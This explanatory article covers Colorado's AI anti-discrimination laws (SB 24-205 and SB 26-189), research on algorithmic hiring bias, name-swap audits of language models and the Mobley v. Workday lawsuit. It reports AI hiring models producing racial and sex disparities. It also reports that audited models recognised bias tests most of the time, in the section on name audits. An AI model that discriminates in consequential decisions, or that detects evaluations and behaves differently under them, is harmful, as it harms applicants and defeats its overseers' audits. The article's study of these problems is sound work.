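# The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act: what it required, why it did not start in February 2026, and what replaces it in January 2027

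## What is the Colorado AI Act, and is it in force?

The Colorado AI Act is a US state law against discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or a place at a school. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 as Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act). It did not take effect on February 1, 2026, although some sources still give that date, and Colorado has not penalized anyone under it. Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act) replaces it and applies to decisions that businesses make on or after January 1, 2027.

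The legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls the 2024 Act the country's first comprehensive state AI law, with a duty of reasonable care for companies that build or use "high-risk" systems. Being first drew national attention to the Act. Congress had passed nothing comparable, so businesses far outside Colorado read the text as a sign of what other states might do.

### The dates

In his signing statement, Governor Polis expressed "reservations" about how the law might affect innovation and competition, according to News From The States. On August 28, 2025, after a special session in which lawmakers could not agree on amendments, he signed a bill that moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, as the law firm Akin explains in *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

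The June start date did not hold either. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and later that month a federal magistrate judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law. Polis signed the replacement on May 14, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) describes the signing as years in the making.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | Polis signs the 2024 Act, with a start date of February 1, 2026 |
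| August 28, 2025 | Polis signs the postponement to June 30, 2026 |
| February 1, 2026 | The original start date passes and no duties begin |
| April 27, 2026 | A federal court suspends enforcement |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs the 2026 Act |
| June 30, 2026 | The postponed start date passes with enforcement still suspended |
| January 1, 2027 | The 2026 Act replaces the 2024 text and covers decisions from this day on |

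Colorado could not penalize anyone under the 2024 Act. The Act imposed no duties before June 30, 2026, so no business could break it before then. By that day, the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) had forbidden the state attorney general to start enforcement or an investigation. Akin notes that the Act gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the Act as "never implemented". The Act formally remained law after June 30 because its repeal takes effect only at the start of 2027. In August, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) was still citing a rulemaking power from it.

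Many compliance guides still give the old dates, though most were probably correct when written. Akin's note gives June 30, 2026 as the new effective date, which was correct in September 2025 but is now misleading. Other pieces were already out of date when published. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) appeared on June 8 and described the country's first real AI enforcement deadline as 22 days away. The court had suspended enforcement six weeks earlier, and Polis had signed the replacement on May 14.

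The 2026 Act is much narrower than the law it replaces. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), it drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk-management programs and the impact assessments (written studies of a system's risks), and focuses on telling people when software contributed to a decision against them. An old guide with the wrong date usually lists the wrong duties too, which is the costlier mistake because a company may pay for an impact assessment that Colorado no longer requires.

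Lawyers generally call the 2024 law the Colorado AI Act and the 2026 law, SB 26-189, the ADMT Act, after the "automated decision-making technology" it regulates. But the Colorado Attorney General's page for the new rules, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, uses "ADMT Act" for the 2024 bill. The page also covers House Bill 26-1263, a separate law on chatbots that starts on the same day as the 2026 Act and shares a set of draft rules with it. Bill numbers are therefore the safest way to tell the laws apart. A compliance guide that never mentions SB 26-189 is describing the 2024 law, which Colorado has never enforced.

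### What happens on January 1, 2027

Section 5 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets January 1, 2027 as the new effective date, and other sections require the attorney general to adopt rules on or before that day. The effective date does not depend on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, although Davis Polk's note says it does. Late rules would leave businesses with less guidance, but the duties in the statute would still begin.

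The timetable is tight, because the rules were still an interim draft at the public hearing on October 26, 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final version only shortly before the January 2027 start and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months after publication. The attorney general's department had offered a softer measure, a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw reasonably objects that such a statement does not bind anyone later.

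The April court order gives businesses more solid protection, because it also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, including the 2026 Act. It shields businesses from enforcement by the attorney general for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request. If the attorney general adopted them on December 15, for instance, xAI would have until January 12, and the court would rule after that. So unless the court changes its order, the attorney general will probably be unable to act on violations that occur in the first weeks after the 2026 Act takes effect.

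### Developers, deployers and consequential decisions

Both laws divide responsibility between the business that makes a system and the business that uses it. Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applications out of 100. A hotel chain in Denver buys the program to screen applicants for front-desk jobs and interviews only those who score 70 or more. Under both laws, the software company is a developer and the hotel chain is a deployer.

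The 2026 Act's definition of a developer includes a business that sells or licenses a regulated system, one that builds a component meant for such a system, and one that deliberately alters a tool so that it becomes a regulated system. A consultancy that turned a general document-sorting tool into a hiring tool for its clients would therefore be a developer. The tool's original maker, if unaffiliated with the consultancy, would not be a developer of the altered version. A hotel chain that wrote its own scoring program and kept it in-house would be only a deployer.

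Colorado's legislation treats the two separately because each knows things the other does not. The software company knows what data it used to train the program and where the program tends to fail. The hotel chain knows who applied, who got an interview and what the job involves. Neither can easily detect discrimination alone, and much of the dispute over the legislation has been about how much each must tell the other and which of them should pay when something goes wrong.

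The 2026 Act extends the term "consumer" to employees, to job applicants who live in Colorado, and to anyone whom a business in Colorado evaluates for access to an opportunity in the state.

A consequential decision is one that affects a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for, or compensation in certain areas of life. The 2026 Act lists education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Prices and terms can also count. For example, a lender makes a consequential decision if it offers an applicant a loan on terms so bad that they amount to a refusal.

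The software must also contribute enough to the decision. The 2024 Act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, which make consequential decisions or are a substantial factor in making them. The 2026 Act regulates "covered" automated decision-making technology (ADMT). ADMT processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a recommendation, that someone uses in a decision about an individual. It is covered only if its output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome. The hotel chain's program meets that standard because a score of 69 ends an application. A program that only schedules interviews would not meet it.

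### Discrimination by treatment and by impact

The 2024 Act's central term was algorithmic discrimination, which meant any use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact disadvantaging people with a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. "Treatment" and "impact" are separate ideas in American discrimination law.

Suppose 100 of the 200 applicants are men and 100 are women, and the program requires 70 points from men and 80 from women for an interview. This is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A woman with 75 points could prove it by changing only her sex on the form, because a man with the same score would get an interview.

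Now suppose instead that the program has no information about anyone's sex and applies the same pass mark to everybody, but gives a failing score to any applicant with a career break of more than a year. Ten of the men and 40 of the women have had such a break, and everybody else passes. The hotel chain then interviews 90 men and 60 women:

| | Applicants | With a long career break | Interviewed | Interview rate |
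|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |

The women's interview rate is two-thirds of the men's. Changing an applicant's recorded sex would not help anyone here, because a man with a long career break also fails. The rule doesn't mention sex but still disadvantages women as a group, which is called disparate impact. It can happen without ill intent at the software company or the hotel chain, and neither may notice it unless someone compares the interview rates for men and women.

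The hotel chain could have a gap of this size without breaking the law, because US employment law lets an employer defend a test that produces unequal results by showing that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The case would depend on whether a year away from work helps predict how well a person will run a front desk. Because the 2024 definition included the word "unlawful", the Act did not require equal results for every group.

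Its opponents still object most strongly to the "impact" half of the definition. In *xAI v. Weiser*, a summary of the lawsuit, Gibson (2026) describes the argument that some disparity is inevitable, so businesses threatened with liability will adjust their systems until the groups have equal outcomes. In the example, the software company might raise the scores of women with career breaks until the two interview rates matched, and the challengers consider that kind of adjustment wrong in itself.

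The 2026 Act leaves the definition of unlawful discrimination to existing statutes and does not use the term "algorithmic discrimination". It confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under those statutes when covered ADMT has materially influenced a decision.

### An AI law inside a consumer protection statute

Colorado's attorney general is the state's elected chief legal officer, who heads the Department of Law, represents the state in court and enforces many of its statutes. The current attorney general, Phil Weiser, has used the office for much more than consumer fraud cases. The Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado* counts 80 lawsuits against the Trump administration that he filed or joined between January 2025 and early September 2026. Weiser is also the defendant in xAI's case, because a company that wants to stop a state law normally sues the official who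 would enforce it.

Colorado's legislature placed both AI laws in the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, a general statute against dishonest business conduct. The attorney general already enforces that statute, so the state did not have to set up a new AI regulator. The 2026 Act also makes every violation of its terms a "deceptive trade practice", which leaves the state with less to prove. If the hotel chain uses its scoring program in 2027 without giving applicants the notice that the 2026 Act requires, the attorney general does not have to show that the omission deceived anyone.

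Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the 2026 Act gives individuals no new right to sue. A rejected applicant who believes the program screened her out because of her sex can complain to the attorney general's office, but it may not act. To sue, she needs an older law, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. The 2026 Act leaves those older rights intact and bars the hotel chain from using its compliance with the new rules as a defense.

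## How do automated decision systems discriminate, and how often?

Automated decision systems discriminate mostly by reproducing patterns in their training data, and they can do so without any information about race or sex. Nobody knows how common this is across the economy, because vendors rarely let outsiders examine their data. In the best measurement so far, a 2026 study of one hiring vendor, about one job in ten had a gap against Black applicants large enough to attract scrutiny under federal guidelines. Tests of language models in the same year mostly found small gaps or none, and several favored Black and female applicants.

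### How a program can disadvantage a group it has no data on

To build a scoring program for the Denver hotel chain, the software company collects the files of past applicants and gives each one a label, such as "good hire" or "poor hire". Machine-learning software then finds the characteristics that tend to go with each label and uses them to score new applicants.

The labels may be biased. If they record whom the managers hired, and those managers preferred men, the program that best predicts the labels will favor men too. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a case of this at a British medical school in the 1980s. An employee who wanted to make admissions more consistent wrote a program to mimic the selectors' earlier decisions. To match them, he had to subtract points for being female or non-Caucasian. Britain's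 Commission for Racial Equality concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. Today's software does the matching automatically, so it can penalize a group without anyone writing down the penalty or noticing it.

An accurate label can also do harm if it measures the wrong thing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a report for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants in its city tend to be poorer, live further out and depend on unreliable buses, a program trained on punctuality will rate them lower, even when they do the job better.

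Deleting race and sex from the files does not solve this, because other details, called proxies, can stand in for them. The career break in the earlier example is a proxy for sex, and a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity in a segregated city. Résumé language can also reveal who applicants are. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes written language as the richest clue to gender in a job search. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that researchers testing nine language models found that the prose of de-identified résumés still revealed demographic identity. A proxy may also carry useful information. A long commute might predict lateness, for example, so removing every proxy may make a program less accurate.

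Unrepresentative data are another problem. If most of the hotel chain's successful receptionists have been young and white, the program has few examples of successful older or Black receptionists. New data may not correct the error, because the chain never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a similar loop in policing, where extra patrols in a neighborhood produce more recorded crime there, which then appears to justify the patrols.

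When many employers buy software from one vendor, an applicant who does badly with that software may do badly with all of them. Researchers call this shared reliance on the same or similar software an algorithmic monoculture.

### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, uses a rule of thumb to decide which gaps in selection rates deserve attention. An investigator divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The result is the impact ratio, and a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, is a warning sign.

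In the hotel example, the women's impact ratio is 60% divided by 90%, or 0.67, which is below the threshold. The program would have had to pass 72 of the 100 women to reach 0.8.

The gap must also be too large to put down to chance. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, and a result of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant. Here 150 of the 200 applicants passed, so the overall rate is 0.75:

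z = (0.90 − 0.60) / √(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 4.9

If there were only ten men and ten women, and nine men and six women passed, the impact ratio would still be 0.67. But z would fall to about 1.5, and chance could easily explain the difference. Failing both parts of the test can start an investigation, but it does not prove a violation, because the employer can still defend the criterion as necessary for the job.

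The answer depends heavily on which applicants the investigator counts together. Suppose the hotel chain also uses the software to hire kitchen staff, with a model that happens to favor women:

| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front desk | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (women) |
| Kitchen | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.67 (men) |
| Both jobs together | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 1.00 |

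An auditor who saw only the bottom row would find nothing wrong, although both jobs fail the test.

### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that real hiring data can hide gaps in this way. It uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose clients ask job applicants to play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

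For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. It recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5 out of 1, on average 58% of them. The researchers treat the others as rejected because a position drew about 2,400 applications on average, far more than recruiters could read.

The federal guidelines apply to each job separately, and some positions failed the test even though the overall numbers look acceptable. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test for Black applicants, 10.6% failed both parts of the test. For Asian applicants the figure was 5.3% of 883 positions, and for White applicants it was 0.5%. These figures include a correction for the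 false alarms that so many tests would produce. Without it, the share for Black applicants rises to 17.6%.

About 40,000 applications from Black applicants, more than a quarter of their total, went to positions that failed the test for Black applicants. The models would have recommended another 11,513 of those applications if they had recommended them at the same rate as those from the most selected group. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. The gaps arose even though the games did not overtly involve race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it.

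About 60% of the applicants had no race on record, so the results are based only on the rest. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the affected jobs, because many positions had too few applicants whose race was known to test. They also had no data on how well applicants would have done the work, so they cannot tell whether a job-related reason explains a gap or whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. A game is a very different test from a résumé screen, so their rate of one job in ten may not hold for other vendors.

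The researchers also found that under this monoculture, more people were rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce, regardless of how many applications they made. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected every time. Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused game results for 330 days, so one poor session could affect a person's applications for most of a year.

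To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers ran a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 models. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But an applicant would have had to apply for about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been unrelated.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejections were about as common in that experiment as chance would predict. The comparison is limited because the economists designed their applicants to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ, and several recruiters might well reject the same weak candidate independently. Bommasani and colleagues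 therefore showed that the outcomes were linked, but not how much of the link is unfair.

### When only the name changes

An audit that changes only the name on a résumé is a cleaner test of disparate treatment. Economists developed the method in the early 2000s to test human employers, and researchers now use it on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Early results conflicted. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, and the other found neither.

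In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the test on 14 models from eight developers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone screen.

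| Model | White "yes" rate minus Black "yes" rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (no clear difference from zero) |

Only the oldest model favored White names; the 13 later models either favored Black names or showed no clear gap. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested favored women, one of them by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they trained newer models to behave well and have since moved closer to neutral. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and their comparison includes only one model from before the suggested overcorrection.

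The averages also understate how much a name can matter to one applicant, who may lose an interview because of it. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of these differences canceled out, which left a gap of three points.

A more recent audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found even less evidence of discrimination. It sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated job, loan and emergency-care cases one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, which chance could explain.

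The method also has a weakness, because models can recognize the test. When the four applications in a group were identical except for the names, the models declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the models then volunteered that description only 2% of the time. The researchers still detected no racial gap in the hiring rankings. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect.

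Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating this as proof that a deployed system is fair. They used short instructions, 12 invented profiles for each type of decision, and names as the only clue to race and sex. Other clues might produce different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on how the researchers signaled a person's group. A commercial product may also add its own criteria, data and pass marks to the underlying model.

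A name audit also cannot detect a proxy, because it holds the rest of the résumé constant. The hotel chain's program would pass such an audit despite its gap between men and women. The reassuring audits therefore do not contradict the pymetrics study, since they tested for disparate treatment, while Bommasani and colleagues measured disparate impact.

### Were human recruiters fairer?

A biased program might still discriminate less than the people it replaces. In the original name experiment, published in 2004, employers in Boston and Chicago called back about 9.7% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names, an impact ratio of 0.67, the same as in the hotel example. The later experiment at 108 large companies found callback rates of around 24% with a gap of 1.6 percentage points, a ratio of roughly 0.93.

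GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points was slightly larger than the gap at those companies, but most newer models had smaller gaps, often in the other direction. This doesn't show that software is now fairer, because the companies were choosing whom to contact for real vacancies, while the models answered a one-word question about invented people. Some of the companies also probably screened applications with software, so their gap may not reflect human decisions alone. There is no study in which recruiters and a deployed system evaluate the same real applicants and someone later checks who could do the job.

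### Mobley v. Workday

The most important court test of these questions so far is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software handles job applications for thousands of employers. The case will help settle whether a software vendor can be liable under federal discrimination laws. This matters for Colorado because the 2026 Act leaves discrimination claims to older statutes, including those federal laws.

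Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes his allegations. Mobley has a degree in finance and says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onward, met the requirements and was rejected every time. He says one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He blames screening tools that he alleges rely on biased training data and on tests that disadvantage people with depression.

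Workday replied that it only supplies software and that employment discrimination law does not cover it. Judge Lin disagreed in July 2024. The federal statutes count an employer's agents as employers. She reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the rejecting. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting this theory, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

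To show what would happen if the law did not reach vendors, the judge described a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and nobody else would be. But she said a spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

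Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination and his argument that Workday was an employment agency, but let his disparate impact claims continue. According to Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she did so because the number and timing of the rejections made it plausible that software had turned him down for something other than his qualifications. The ruling did not establish that Workday discriminated, since a judge must accept a plaintiff's factual allegations at that stage.

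In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

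Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the judge on November 10, 2026 to reject those classes and break up the age group. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyze age because the data contain no ages. It also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will naturally report rejections from both kinds of employer. The missing age data are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, because nobody can calculate an impact ratio for age without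 knowing applicants' ages.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Lin will hear both of the company's requests on March 9, 2027.

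## What did the 2024 law require?

The 2024 Act, which Colorado never enforced, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from algorithmic discrimination. It also gave them specific tasks, including yearly impact assessments and notices to applicants, and presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it completed them.

### High-risk systems and consequential decisions

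The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers nearly all machine-learning software, but most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems, which were those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. The same program could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another, depending on its use. A tool that summarizes text would not be high-risk if the Denver hotel chain used it on guest reviews, but it could be if the chain used it on job applications.

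The law defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident got any of eight things, or on their cost or terms: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A lender could therefore make a consequential decision by setting a loan's interest rate as well as by refusing the loan.

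Advertising was a borderline case. Harris, McArthur and Metrey (2025) argue in *Colorado Special Session Update*, a note from the law firm Hudson Cook, that a platform choosing who sees a loan advertisement probably makes no consequential decision, because it neither grants credit nor changes the terms. A lender might be making one if its own AI system picks the terms in a personalized advertisement.

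An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in a consequential decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The first version of the test, in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024), included only those two conditions. The final text also counted any prediction, recommendation or other content about a person that someone used "as a basis" for the decision, which made it hard for a company to argue that a score was only one consideration among many.

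The Act exempted systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", such as converting every application to the same file format. It also exempted systems that detect patterns in past decisions, for example by alerting a personnel director that one manager has started rejecting far more people than usual. The second exemption applied only if the system was not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without "sufficient human review", which the Act did not define.

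The law also listed 18 technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and some chatbots. But a technology lost this exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A technology that did neither was not high-risk anyway, so the list seems to have changed nothing. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), a brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that the bill's sponsor included the list for clarity and to win support from companies worried about the law's breadth.

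### A chatbot and a score

If the hotel chain put a chatbot on its careers page only to explain the pay and the shifts, the chatbot would play no part in hiring decisions. The chain would only have to make sure applicants knew they were dealing with an AI system. This disclosure duty covered all AI systems intended to interact with consumers, whether or not they were high-risk, unless it would be obvious to a reasonable person that they were dealing with AI.

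Now suppose the chatbot also asks about experience and marks some applicants as unsuitable, and recruiters skip those applicants. The chatbot is then high-risk. The law excluded chatbots that answer questions under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, but such a policy would not exempt the chain's chatbot, because recruiters use its output as a basis for their decisions.

The Act's reach is less clear if a hotel chain's chatbot wrongly tells a woman that all front-desk staff work nights, so she never applies. She has lost a chance at the job, but nobody at the chain has decided anything about her. The Act probably did not cover this case, because a "substantial factor" had to assist in making a decision. Her lawyer could argue that turning someone away at the first question is a denial.

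The other hard case is a score that a manager usually follows. If the hotel chain dropped its automatic pass mark of 70, a manager might read every application next to the program's score and agree with the score 95 times out of 100. The program would still be high-risk, even though the manager makes the final decision, because its score assists in the decision and could change it. The attorney general would not have to show that the score changed any particular result. Harris and colleagues likewise expect the Act to cover a mortgage scoring model even if a human underwriter signs the final decision.

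The Act would probably also apply to a manager who agreed with the score only half the time, since the test was whether the score could alter the outcome. This breadth made "substantial factor" one of the most disputed terms in the Act. In the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado's Anti-Discrimination in AI Act* (2024), the attorney general's staff asked the public whether the definition was clear enough. The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024) included an exemption for any "preparatory task", which might have covered a program that ranks candidates before a manager opens their files. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which the legislature created to study changes, listed the definition in its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) among the issues on which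 the two sides firmly disagreed.

### What counted as algorithmic discrimination

The Act named 12 protected characteristics, including reproductive health and limited proficiency in English, and added any other classification that state or federal law protects. It also applied to perceived characteristics, so it would cover an applicant whom a program penalized because her name made her seem foreign-born, even if she was born in Colorado.

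Rice and colleagues think the word "unlawful" in the definition may show that the sponsor wanted to apply existing civil rights law to AI without expanding it. That is the more natural reading, because otherwise the word would add nothing. The industry groups still found the phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact" potentially vague and proposed replacing it with a reference to violations of existing anti-discrimination laws. Governor Polis wanted a larger change, and in his signing statement he urged lawmakers to concentrate on intentional discrimination. That would have removed most of the Act's effect on programs like the one that penalizes career breaks.

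The law did not count two uses of a high-risk system as algorithmic discrimination, as long as the system was used solely for that purpose. One was a company testing its own system for discrimination. The hotel chain could run old applications through its program to compare results for men and women, and the test itself would not be a violation.

A company could also use a system to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool" in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The hotel chain might use software to find qualified people from groups that rarely apply and invite them to do so, even though the software would treat people differently by race or sex. The chain could not safely rely on this exception to add ten points to every woman's score, because that would change who succeeds within the pool without enlarging it. But the Act did not define "pool", so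 a company might have argued that a shortlist is one. The exception gave no protection against claims under other discrimination laws.

A last exclusion covered private clubs that are not open to the public, which federal civil rights law also exempts.

### Reasonable care and the presumption

Reasonable care is a standard of conduct and does not guarantee a result. Rice and colleagues contrast it with the outright bans on algorithmic discrimination that some other legislators had proposed. They expect that an enforcer would have judged whether a company had done enough by looking at the circumstances and industry standards.

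Suppose two hotel chains use the same program, and at both it recommends women for interviews at a lower rate because of career breaks. One chain compares the rates every few months, notices the gap and gets the software company to correct it. The other never compares them. The women who lost interviews suffered the same harm at both chains, but the first has a much better claim to have used reasonable care.

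The duty covered risks that a company knew about or could reasonably foresee. Developers had to consider only the "intended and contracted uses" of their systems, so the software company would not be responsible for the risks created by a landlord who used its hiring program to screen tenants. The deployer's duty had no such limit, so the landlord would be responsible for those risks.

Because companies could not know in advance what a court would find reasonable, the Act told courts to presume that a company had used reasonable care if it completed the tasks listed for it and met any further requirements in the attorney general's rules. The presumption was rebuttable, so the attorney general could still win with evidence of carelessness. For example, a chain that commissioned an impact assessment, read that the program disadvantaged women and carried on as before would have completed the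 task but might well lose the case. The three industry groups wanted the law to treat compliance as conclusive proof of reasonable care.

The wording was slightly circular, because a company earned the presumption by complying with "this section", which included the duty of reasonable care itself. The official summary of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), instead lists specific tasks the company had to complete, which is almost certainly what lawmakers meant. The Act also required each of those tasks separately, so a company that skipped one lost the presumption and violated the Act, even if its system had never discriminated against anyone.

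### What developers had to do

A developer had to give each deployer enough information to use the system properly and to assess it. The software company would have to summarize the type of data it had used to train its hiring program and explain the program's purpose, known limits and foreseeable risks of discrimination. It would also have to explain how it had tested for discrimination, what it had done to reduce the risk, and how the hotel chain's staff should monitor the scores. It could provide much of this in a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs.

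The Act let both developers and deployers withhold trade secrets. A deployer that did so had to tell the consumer and state the basis for it. Developers had no equivalent duty, so a hotel chain using a developer's software might not learn that the developer had left out something important. According to Rice and colleagues, civil society groups strongly opposed the exception, which they saw as a loophole.

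Developers also had to publish a statement on their website or in a public inventory about the kinds of high-risk systems they offered and how they managed the risk of discrimination. They had 90 days to update it after an "intentional and substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. A deployer that made such a change to a system it had bought would also take on a developer's duties.

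If a developer's own testing showed that a system already in use had caused discrimination, or probably had, the developer had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. The same deadline applied when a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination. Rice and colleagues note that this requirement went further than the Connecticut bill on which Colorado modeled its law. Software companies objected that they could not easily discover what was happening inside their customers' businesses. That is a fair point about their own testing, but it does not apply to credible reports, because deployers supplied that information.

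### What deployers had to do

A deployer needed a risk-management policy and program that set out the people and procedures it used to find and reduce the risk of discrimination. The program had to be reasonable in light of the company's size, the system's uses, the sensitivity of the data and a recognized framework. The Act named two frameworks: the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal standards agency NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI.

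The deployer then had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days after an intentional and substantial modification became available. The assessment had to cover:

- the system's purpose, uses and benefits
- any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it
- the kinds of data that go into the system, and its outputs
- the measures of performance that the company used, and the system's known limits
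- what the company told consumers, and how it monitored the system after launch

A company could use one assessment for several comparable systems, or reuse a similar assessment it had written to comply with another law. It had to keep its assessments for at least three years after it last used the system. If the attorney general demanded them, the company had 90 days to hand them over, but it did not have to publish them.

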